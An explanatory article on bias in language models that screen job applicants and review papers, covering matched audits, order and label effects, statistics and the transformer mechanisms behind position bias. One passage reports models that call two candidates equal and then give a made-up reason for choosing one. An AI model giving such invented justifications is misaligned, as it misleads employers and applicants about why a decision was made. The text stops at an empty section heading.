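# Bias in language models that screen job applicants and review papers: what audits have found

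## How do language models select applicants and papers, and how is bias measured?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue or answer a user's text. Employers now give these models résumés and ask which applicants deserve an interview. Researchers give them unpublished papers and ask for a peer review, the written assessment that journals and conferences use to decide whether to accept a paper. In both cases, the answer should depend on merit. Auditors of these systems use "bias" to mean a consistent shift in the answers caused by something else, such as an applicant's name, the order in which two résumés appear, or how confident a paper's prose sounds.

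In December 2025, SHRM, an association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In the survey, 39% of respondents said their HR departments used AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses, along with writing job postings and scheduling interviews. Because the survey covered all kinds of AI, it does not show how many employers use language models to screen résumés. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller firms and public agencies use general-purpose models without modification, but note that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

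The use of language models is somewhat better measured in peer review. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that the publisher Frontiers surveyed roughly 1,600 researchers and found that over half had used AI when reviewing. Some reviewers use language models even when they are banned. ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited the models, and 22.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey had used one anyway, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Other conferences use the models openly. AAAI-26, for example, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026).

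### What goes in and what comes out

The evaluating model, which scores or chooses, receives one long text called the prompt. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built typical hiring prompts from 801 real applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. Each contained a description of the post, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers to interview questions. The researchers asked the model for a prose summary of the applicant's qualifications, marks from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They analysed only the overall recommendation, but requested the rest because models tend to give better marks when they first write out their reasons.

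Older screening software learned from an employer's past ratings of applicants, but a language model can score applicants using only its general training and a few lines of instructions. A school district can therefore set one up quickly, without teaching it what a good teacher there looks like. Unless the district tests the model first, no one will have compared its scores with anything before the first applicant arrives.

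Models review papers in much the same way. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave six models the text and captions, but not the figures, of 504 anonymised papers from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The models also received instructions adapted from those given to human reviewers. Each model listed strengths, weaknesses and suggestions for each paper. It also marked soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4, gave a mark for its own confidence, and rated the paper overall from 1 to 10.

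### Three ways of asking

In isolated scoring, the model receives one résumé or paper at a time and gives it a score, and ordinary software then sorts the scores. In pairwise comparison, the model receives two candidates at once and must choose one. In list ranking, it receives several at once and returns an order or a shortlist.

The choice of method affects what an audit can find. When a model scores each document alone, the score cannot depend on which other candidates are in the prompt or who comes first. For this reason, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had every résumé scored alone and then counted the higher-scoring one in each pair as the winner. However, separate scores are coarse, and frequent ties can hide a slight preference. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared a confidently worded and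 a cautiously worded version of each paper, GPT-5.5 gave both the same overall rating 72% of the time.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, argues that comparing applicants side by side brings out models' gender preferences. Twenty-two models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the applicant with a female first name in 56.9% of pairwise comparisons. When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, the difference in ratings between male and female applicants was negligible.

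Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements than marking applicants one at a time. A hundred applicants need a hundred individual marks, but they form 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons if the model sees each pair in both orders. Sorting methods need far fewer comparisons, provided that the model's choices are consistent. If it puts A above B, B above C and C above A, its choices don't identify a top candidate. Castleman and colleagues point out that a model which always recognised the better of two applicants would never produce such a cycle. List ranking needs only one request, but it places all the applicants in one long prompt, where an applicant's position may help or hurt them.

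### The matched audit

A model that gives women higher marks than men on average may be biased, or the women in that pool may be better qualified. Gaebler and colleagues found that a model selected teaching applicants at somewhat different rates across groups, but they could not tell from the rates alone whether the model was biased or the applicants differed. Some legal tests of bias consider only such rates. To find the cause, an auditor has to hold qualifications constant. A matched audit does this by changing one feature of a document, such as the name, and keeping the rest the same.

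British researchers were using fictitious applications to study discrimination by about 1970, long before language models screened job applicants. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They chose the first names most distinctive of Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Jerome, that people did not associate with the race the records indicated. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African American-sounding names about one for every 15.

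Earlier researchers had sent trained actors to job interviews, but two actors never match in every respect, and they know what the study is about. Résumés avoid both problems.

The design works even better with a language model than with an employer. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across many employers. A model can handle each request with no record of earlier ones, so an auditor can show it every version of every document. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. To check that the models recognized the intended race and sex of the invented applicants, they asked the models to state both. In most cases, the answers were as intended more than 90% of the time.

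Later audits have been larger. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, for a total of 29,808 documents. The versions differ in several identity cues, the details that suggest who an applicant is: name and honorific, pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Changing these cues together is realistic, because real résumés combine them, but it doesn't show which cue caused a difference in the models' answers. Keita and colleagues needed a further experiment to separate the effect of the name, honorific and pronouns from that of the adjectives. Recent audits also don't always test recent models, and the five tested here include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

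### Counterbalancing, and what an average hides

When a prompt contains two candidates, one résumé is usually a little stronger, and one has to come first. Auditors counterbalance these differences by showing the model the same candidates again with their names or positions swapped, so that each name appears equally often with the stronger résumé, or each candidate appears equally often in first place.

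In one of Rozado's experiments, the models' preference for the label "Candidate A" looked like a small bias towards men. The models saw "Candidate A" in place of every man's name and "Candidate B" in place of every woman's, and they chose A 52.3% of the time. When Rozado alternated the labels between the sexes, the models chose men and women equally often.

Repeating each comparison with the order reversed also shows how many individual decisions depend on position. For example, showing 100 pairs of applicants in both orders produces 200 choices.

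| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Choices for the first-listed | Choices for the second-listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same applicant wins twice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First-listed applicant wins twice | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Second-listed applicant wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

In 40 of the 100 pairs, swapping the order of the two applicants changes who gets the interview, even though the first-listed applicant wins only 60% of the choices (120 of 200).

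The two figures measure different things. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the first-listed applicant wins in both orders, *b* the number in which the second-listed applicant does, and *n* the number of pairs. The first-listed share is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2*n*, and the share of unstable pairs is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. If the 40 unstable pairs had split 20 and 20, first-listed applicants would have won exactly half of all choices, and an auditor who looked only at that share would have missed the instability.

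Randomness, rather than order, may explain some of the 40 pairs without a stable winner. A model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher settings it picks others more often. A model that chose winners at random would leave about 50 of the 100 pairs without a stable winner. To tell an order effect from noise, the auditor has to send the identical prompt several times and see how much the answers vary.

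Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected ten reviews of each of ten papers. Ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the ten-point scale. They left the temperature at its default because several of their models accept no other value. Rozado drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each pair and used the same temperature after swapping the names.

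### Flip rate and validity

The count of 40 in 100 is a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only an irrelevant feature changes. The feature here is order, but it can also be a name or a page layout. Flip rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly because studies define a flip differently. Chen and Xiao count any change in the result of a pair, including a tie that becomes a win. Macharla Vasu and colleagues count a paper only if its two versions score on opposite sides of an acceptance threshold of 4.5.

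A flip does not show which of the two answers was wrong. Chen and Xiao stress that a new layout can correct a bad decision as well as change a good one to a bad one. To judge correctness, an auditor needs candidates whose ranking is already known. The auditor can then measure validity, which is how often the model ranks the stronger candidate higher.

Castleman and colleagues tested whether models pick the better-qualified of two applicants. They took real job advertisements and had language models write, for each, a résumé that met every stated requirement. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three requirements, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three of the "preferred" qualifications. When the two résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better applicant in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed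 by three, it did so in 98% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini picked the better applicant in only 50% to 59% of the pairs that differed by one qualification, mostly because it declined to choose, which counted as a failure. For the median model, refusals made up 93% of failures.

When two applicants are equally qualified, the model should decline to choose between them. If the employer requires a choice, it isn't a serious problem in itself if the winner changes when the comparison is repeated. The auditor instead checks whether one group wins more than half the time.

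A screening method can be stable without being valid. Chen and Xiao tested an old keyword-matching method, BM25, alongside several small open models. BM25 changed only 4% of its decisions when the presentation changed, partly because the test kept the key phrases in every version, but it ranked the stronger applicant higher in just 49% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, in its best configuration, ranked the stronger applicant higher in 78% of pairs but changed 30% of its decisions when the presentation changed.

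### Significance and size

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect. Researchers customarily call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. For a given difference, the p-value shrinks as the number of trials grows, so audits of language models can produce extremely small p-values because many trials are easy to run. Rozado's 56.9% comes from 30,690 choices and has a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵³. Nearly the same split in 100 choices, 57 to 43, would have a p-value of about 0.2 and would not be significant.

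Measures of effect size do not depend on the number of trials. Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two proportions, is 0.28 for Rozado's pairwise result. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For the marks given in isolation, the p-value is also tiny, about 10⁻⁵⁸, but Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, is 0.09.

A small average difference in ratings can still change many decisions if the ratings are near the cut-off. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that confident rather than cautious wording raised papers' mean rating from 4.2 to 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7.7 to 8.0 with Qwen3 VL. Both increases were highly statistically significant. With Claude, 21.0% of papers passed the acceptance cut-off only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious version. With Qwen3 VL, whose ratings were far above the cut-off, 0.2% passed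 only in the confident version.

### What a matched audit cannot show

No one hires the invented applicants in a matched audit, so it cannot show which would do the job better. Tests of validity come closer, but they establish only that a model can identify qualifications in a résumé. Castleman and colleagues call good results on these tests necessary but not sufficient. When they switched to anonymised real résumés, validity fell by 0.09 on average.

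An audit also can't detect the effect of cues that the auditor didn't change. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the text. An audit that swapped names would correctly find no effect. But the models they tested could still infer race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text, and the audit could not rule out that these inferences affected the scores.

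Even Bertrand and Mullainathan, who dealt with real employers, measured invitations to interview rather than job offers. A model usually makes its choice before anyone is invited to interview, and a recruiter may overrule that choice or never look at it. Applicants may also differ far more than Rozado's closely matched CVs, in which case a slight preference for one name would seldom change who is hired. It could make a considerable difference among a few nearly equal finalists.

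## Does the order of the candidates change who is chosen?

When a language model compares two similar applicants, the order of their résumés often determines which one it chooses. Auditors have found this effect in nearly every model they have tested for it, including several tested in late 2026. Some models favour the first candidate and others the last, and the same model may do either, depending on how strong the candidates are.

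### The advantage of coming first

One of the largest measurements comes from Rozado's experiment on first names, in which the models somewhat favoured women. Rozado had 13 models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, each of the 22 tested models chose the better-qualified candidate from two CVs for that profession. The model then received the same pair in a new session with the names swapped. About 0.4% of the answers were unusable, for example because the model refused to choose.

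The models picked the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of valid choices. Twenty-one of the 22 models picked the first candidate more often by a statistically significant margin, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking picked the second more often. The effect of order (Cohen's *h* = 0.55) was about twice as large as the effect of first names.

Rozado writes that the names were swapped between the two CVs. Rozado later writes that the candidates swapped positions, but this could refer to the names alone, since a name changes position when it moves to the other CV. The CVs may therefore have stayed in place, in which case no model saw a pair in reverse order. The 63.5% is still a fair average, because the initial order of the CVs was random. Even if all 22 models received the same 700 pairs, the better CV would rarely come first in more than about 54% of them by chance.

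If the CVs did stay in place, the experiment cannot show which decisions depended on order, but the average does imply a minimum share that did. Suppose every model had seen every pair in both orders. For the first-listed candidate to win 63.5% of the choices, the pairs in which the first-listed candidate won both times would have to outnumber those in which the second-listed candidate won both times by 27 in every 100 pairs. Averaged over the models, the chosen candidate would therefore have changed with the order in at least 27% of pairs.

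The first candidate in a prompt is often also labelled "Candidate A" or "number 1", so a preference for the label can look like a preference for the position. Rozado replaced the names with labels and put each label in both positions. Twelve models significantly favoured A and two favoured B. Overall, the models chose A 52.3% of the time (Cohen's *h* = 0.09), a much smaller effect than that of position. Rozado suggests that the label may have mattered only because the letters imply an order.

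Other research has found similar preferences outside hiring. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes work by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which ChatGPT consistently favoured the first option, "Option A". *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), a study of how models pick from large sets of options, reversed the options' index labels as a control and found that the models' preference for early options came mainly from the order rather than the labels.

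### Strong candidates and weak candidates

Rozado's CVs were all of similar quality. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested whether the order effect changes when the candidates are all strong or all weak. GPT-4o-mini wrote résumés at four levels of quality for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents. Three small models then compared pairs of résumés from the same level, in both orders and under several names. The table shows how often each model chose the first-listed résumé at a temperature of 1, based on 192 comparisons per model at each level.

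| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first résumé when both were excellent and the second when both were mediocre or weak. At the second-highest quality level, only Llama 3 8B still favoured the first résumé.

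These percentages are much more extreme than Rozado's, partly because Yin and colleagues looked for pairs in which neither option consistently beat the other, which is where order can matter most. The table therefore describes choices between near-equals, not across an ordinary pool of applicants.

Because names and other details in résumés can also sway a model, Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with paint colours, asking which of two was better for a child's room. They found the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini chose the first-listed colour 98% of the time when the options were Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, but 21% of the time when they were Onyx and Obsidian. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model, did so 91% of the time for the most suitable colours and 2% for the least suitable. The effect is therefore not confined to small models, although Yin and colleagues did not test Claude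 4 Sonnet on résumés.

Given three excellent résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the first 90% of the time. Given three résumés from any one of the three lower quality levels, it chose the middle one between 82% and 92% of the time. Yin and colleagues call this preference for the middle a centrality bias and know of no earlier report of it in people or models. The other two models showed weaker effects. They leaned towards the first of the excellent résumés, though not significantly, and towards the last of the weak ones.

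Preferences for particular names may explain why position affected these two models less. All the names were common among white Americans. In the three-way comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, whereas an even split would have given each name 32 wins. Sex also had some influence in pairs of a man and a woman, but less than order did.

### Does order only break ties?

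Order can break a tie when a model has no preference between two applicants but must name one, or it can cause distortion by overturning a preference that the model does have. Yin and colleagues are more concerned about distortion and consider tie-breaking relatively harmless. A common reply to these findings is that order only breaks ties, and that choosing the first applicant is then no worse than tossing a coin. Tie-breaking does more harm, however, if software always lists applicants alphabetically, because the same surnames would then win every tie.

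If a model picks the first-listed candidate in both orders, each candidate wins once. The model may rate them equally, or it may slightly prefer one of them but give more weight to first place. Single answers at a temperature of 0 cannot show which explanation is correct.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a model rates candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2 to a candidate's rating.

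- With A first, A has 5.2 and B has 5.1. A wins, although the model values B more.
- With B first, B has 5.3 and A has 5. B wins.

Each candidate wins half the time, as if the model rated them equally. The weaker candidate can win when listed first if the bonus for that position is larger than the gap between the two ratings. If the model rated B at 5.3, B would win in either position.

Raising the temperature reveals the hidden preference. In the example, Yin and colleagues represent the extra randomness by adding a number between −0.4 and 0.4, each equally likely, to the first candidate's value. When A comes first, A wins if the number is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When B comes first, B wins if the number is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. Averaged over both orders, B wins (37.5% + 87.5%) / 2 = 62.5% of trials. Two candidates of equal value would each win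 75% of the time when listed first and 50% overall.

This gives three kinds of preference, which an auditor can identify by running every comparison in both orders at two temperatures.

| Preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, many trials |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same candidate wins in both orders | That candidate wins more than half the trials |
| Fragile | The order decides the winner | One candidate wins more than half the trials |
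| Indifferent | The order decides the winner | Each candidate wins half the trials |

The higher temperature reveals the preference but doesn't remove the order effect. In the example, A still wins most of the trials in which it comes first.

Yin and colleagues ran 600 trials for each of 12 pairs of colours and 12 pairs of résumés, with one pair of each kind for each model and quality level. With 600 trials, a model has to choose one option about 54% of the time for the result to be significant. Eight of the colour pairs and five of the résumé pairs reached this threshold. Llama 3 8B showed the clearest preference between résumés, choosing one of two mediocre ones 66% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku chose each résumé almost exactly half the time at every quality level, so its order effects there may have been only tie-breaking.

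One of the five significant résumé results is doubtful, because its p-value is 0.045 and one such result among 12 tests could easily occur by chance. The other four have p-values below 0.001. On this evidence, order overturned a real preference in about a third of the résumé pairs. In the rest, the model either had no preference or had one too slight to detect in 600 trials.

The method assumes that first place helps both candidates equally. If one résumé gained more from first place than the other, it would win more than half the trials even if the model otherwise rated them the same. The method also recovers only the model's preference, and the résumé it prefers may not be the better one. To show that order can make a less qualified applicant win, an auditor needs pairs in which the better résumé is known.

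### When one résumé is known to be stronger

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, created such pairs for 14 jobs in India, including backend software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. Like Castleman and colleagues, they removed required qualifications from a résumé or added preferred ones. Human experts compared a selection of the pairs, and about 80% of their judgements agreed with the intended ranking.

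The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second than when it came first, the opposite of the usual pattern in Rozado's experiment. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

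Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé is then more likely to win than the stronger one. That does not quite follow, because the models could also answer "tie", and ties may account for some of the remaining answers. The result still counts against the idea that order only breaks ties, since the models could have answered "tie" instead of choosing by position.

The models could also usually distinguish the résumés when scoring them one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra each gave a lower average score in 11 of the 14 jobs when a résumé lost one required qualification, and in all 14 when it lost three. Nemotron-3-Ultra was worse at detecting added qualifications. Its average score rose in only nine of the 14 jobs when a résumé gained three preferred ones, so it may have treated some of those pairs as ties.

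Some models choose between equal candidates far more often than others. When Castleman and colleagues tested models on pairs of equally qualified software engineers, GPT-5 declined to choose in 98% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. When a model did choose, its output sometimes described the candidates as equally qualified and then gave a made-up reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" in a résumé formatted much like the other.

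Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When two applications differed only in a detail such as race or a hobby, the models declared a tie every time. Yet the study found that candidates listed first had an advantage as large as any demographic effect it measured. This advantage may not be very large, since none of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

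When a model has to pick a winner, the share of pairs in which its choice changes with the order includes both pairs it would have called a tie and pairs in which the order overturned a preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs each. When ties were not allowed, GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position in both orders, and so changed its winner, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices. When ties are allowed, the study separates two ways the verdict can change with the order. The model may name opposite winners, which is a full reversal, or it may declare a tie in one order and name a winner in the other.

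Tie-breaking thus explains only some order effects. Order matters less when the candidates clearly differ. When Yin and colleagues paired colours from neighbouring quality levels, the models chose the more suitable colour significantly more often. But in Roy and colleagues' experiment, order still mattered even though one résumé had qualifications that the other lacked.

### Longer lists of applicants

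Roy and colleagues also gave the models lists of four résumés, in all 24 possible orders. The models chose the strongest résumé more often than any other, but less often the closer it was to the top of the list. Rozado reports that Puutio and Lin (2025) found the opposite with ChatGPT, which favoured the first résumé it processed over later ones.

Being near the top of a list may be a bigger advantage when the list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, models increasingly chose earlier options as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread. Small models favoured early options especially strongly. The options were not job applicants, so it is uncertain whether a list of a hundred résumés would produce the same shift.

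Labels are hard to avoid in a long list. Du and Liu (2026) point out in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* that a model cannot practically repeat a whole résumé to show which applicant it has chosen, so it has to use an identifier such as a letter or number. Its choice can then be affected by a preference for certain labels as well as for certain positions. Du and Liu developed a separate test for each bias, and their results on two real-world datasets confirmed that both can affect the choice.

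### Comparisons of papers

There is much less evidence on papers. Order can matter only when a model compares papers, and researchers often cancel the order effect without measuring it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, asks models which of two papers has more citations. It shows each pair in both orders and counts an answer only if it is correct both times. This prevents a preference for one position from raising the score, but the score doesn't distinguish answers that change with the order from answers that are wrong in both orders.

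*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It ranks papers by having a model compare many pairs of them. Before the researchers trained the model for this task, it favored papers in one position, and this bias carried over into the final ranking, where a paper's rank was clearly correlated with its identifier number.

The order of the comparisons can also matter. Some ranking systems use Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates both competitors' ratings after each contest. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the final ratings therefore depend on the order in which the system processes the results. Two papers could swap places in the ranking even if every individual verdict stayed the same.

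*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) swapped the order of the papers in each pair and measured how many of a model's judgements stayed the same. The judgements were more consistent when human reviewers had given the two papers very different scores, but the relationship was weak. If order only broke ties between papers of similar quality, consistency should rise sharply as the difference in quality grows. However, review scores are a rough guide to quality, so some pairs with very different scores may have been close in quality.

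## Why does order affect a model, and can the effect be removed?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each word using the text before it but not the text after it. When a prompt contains two résumés, the model can therefore use the first when processing the second, but not the reverse. Engineers can remove this asymmetry by changing the model's internals. An employer who uses a commercial service can't, and has to repeat the request with the résumés in a different order or have the model score each one separately.

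### How a transformer reads a list

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens it can draw on, with more weight on those that match it best. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token, such as the letter labeling the chosen applicant.

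*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect of order to two parts of a model's design. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the position encoding adjusts attention according to the tokens' places in the text. The other operations in a layer treat a token the same way wherever it stands, so order can't affect the result through them.

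The causal mask gives early text more weight. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and any earlier tokens, the third token holds equal shares of all three after one layer. By then, half of the second token's content comes from the first. When the second layer averages the three again, the original tokens' shares in the third token become 61%, 28% and 11%. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%.

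*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a formula for this equal-attention case in a long prompt. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, its influence after *H* layers is (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two or more, it grows without limit towards the start. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for attention that depends on the text. As layers are added, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% for any text.

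Position encodings have the opposite effect. One type, the decay mask, lowers the match between two tokens by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance between them. The more common rotary encoding has a similar but gentler effect. Both favour nearby text, and the end of the prompt is nearest to the answer. Wu and colleagues calculated that when the two effects combine in a model with a decay mask and *t* layers, the most influential text lies about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. For 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens back if *m* is 0.1, and about 50 if *m* is 0.5. The most influential position moves towards the start with more layers and towards the end with stronger decay.

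In real models, the first token does not end up with all the influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. Tokens thus keep more of their own information, which favours recent text. The researchers measured how strongly each position affected the next-word prediction in models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. Influence was often U-shaped, with peaks at the start and the end. Their theory's average error against the measured pattern was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a version without residual connections.

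The position of answers in the training data also matters. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find an item in a list. The networks did better on items at both ends than on items in the middle only when the answers in the training examples were at the two ends.

Models in the same family can favor opposite positions. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen1.5 models to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time, respectively. Larger models usually have more layers, which fits the theory, but they may also differ in training.

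### A place in the text, a place in the list, and a label

A model can prefer the first applicant because of where the résumé appears in the whole prompt, where it appears among the options, or which label it has. The theory above is about position in the whole prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to future work. Yin and colleagues say that the preferences they measured among listed options are a separate phenomenon.

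*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) had models look up one entry in a list of 50, and concluded that the entry's position affected accuracy largely because the models' attention was uneven. But looking up an entry is a simpler task than judging which of two résumés is better.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. When one of 20 documents held the answer, most models did best with that document at the start or the end. When the models chose among four short answers, they generally did best with the correct one in first place, and the last place had no similar advantage. The U-shaped pattern found in long texts therefore doesn't simply carry over to lists of options.

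The same model chose the first of two excellent résumés but the second of two weak ones, which a fixed preference for early or late text also cannot explain. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, overrating options above it and underrating those below. If the first résumé had the most influence, this would raise its rating most when both were strong and lower it most when both were weak. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation and do not see how to extend it to the preference for the middle of three options.

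Label bias has a simpler mechanism. A model that answers with a letter has to produce a token such as "A" or "B", and it may give one of these a higher probability whatever the options are. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, all now old, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The correct answers were spread evenly over four letters, but Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

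Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of labels from the effect of position by first scrambling the letters, so that "B" might come first, and then removing them. They measured how much a model's success at recognising correct answers varied by letter. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so most of its bias came from the labels. Llama-30B still had a pronounced position bias when the labels were removed.

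These tests looked only at the first token of the answer, or at its probability. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions whether the results apply when a model writes out its answer in full, and Du and Liu report that written-out answers have been much more stable when the order of the options changes. Removing the labels can also increase position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote their own multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

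Du and Liu's hiring experiment shows that the effect of a label can be mistaken for the effect of position. They gave models 15 résumés labelled A to O, of which recruiters had approved one for the job. A model with ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) did well when the approved résumé came first. When Du and Liu shuffled the labels, the advantage of first place disappeared, so it had come mainly from the letter "A". The letter "A" also worked best in first place, "D" in fourth and "G" in seventh, which match their places in the alphabet.

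### Random order and repeated requests

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the applicants. This prevents the same people from benefiting every time, but it does not make each choice correct. Suppose one applicant in each of 100 pairs is stronger, and in 40 of those pairs the model picks whoever comes first, regardless of merit. Shuffling gives both applicants in those 40 pairs an equal chance of being picked, so the model still picks the weaker one in about 20 of them.

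Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of requests and identifies the pairs in which order decided the winner. Averaging the two results for such a pair gives a tie. Yin and colleagues propose repeating these comparisons at a higher temperature to reveal any slight preference. At 100 trials per pair, 40 tied pairs would need 4,000 requests. They also suggest involving a human reviewer when the order effect is strong.

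For longer lists, an employer can average the results over different orders. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four applicants to about 1.3 trillion for 15. Zheng and colleagues therefore used rotations, which put each option in each position once, so 15 options need only 15 requests. Averaging does not always improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tried it on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 69.0%, but Qwen1.5-7B's fell from 59.3% to 58.2%.

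Zheng and colleagues also developed a correction that needs less computation. It rotates the options in a sample of about 5% of cases to estimate how much the model favours each label, then removes that preference from the remaining answers. The correction requires the probability the model assigns to each label, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities.

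Instructions alone did little to reduce the unevenness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Zheng and colleagues told the model that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them fairly, the unevenness rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the unevenness only to 4.5 points.

Newer models benefit more from reasoning. Li and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4's gap on English questions fell from 8.1 points to 1.5. But GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points in English, and was 20.8 points in Chinese even with reasoning. Models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, were almost unaffected by position, but they take more time and computation.

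Li and colleagues' questions each had one correct answer, whereas two applicants may be nearly equal. A model can also give the same answers to such questions in any order and still be swayed by the order of résumés. Roy and colleagues found a large order effect in models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though one résumé was designed to be stronger.

### Changing the model's attention

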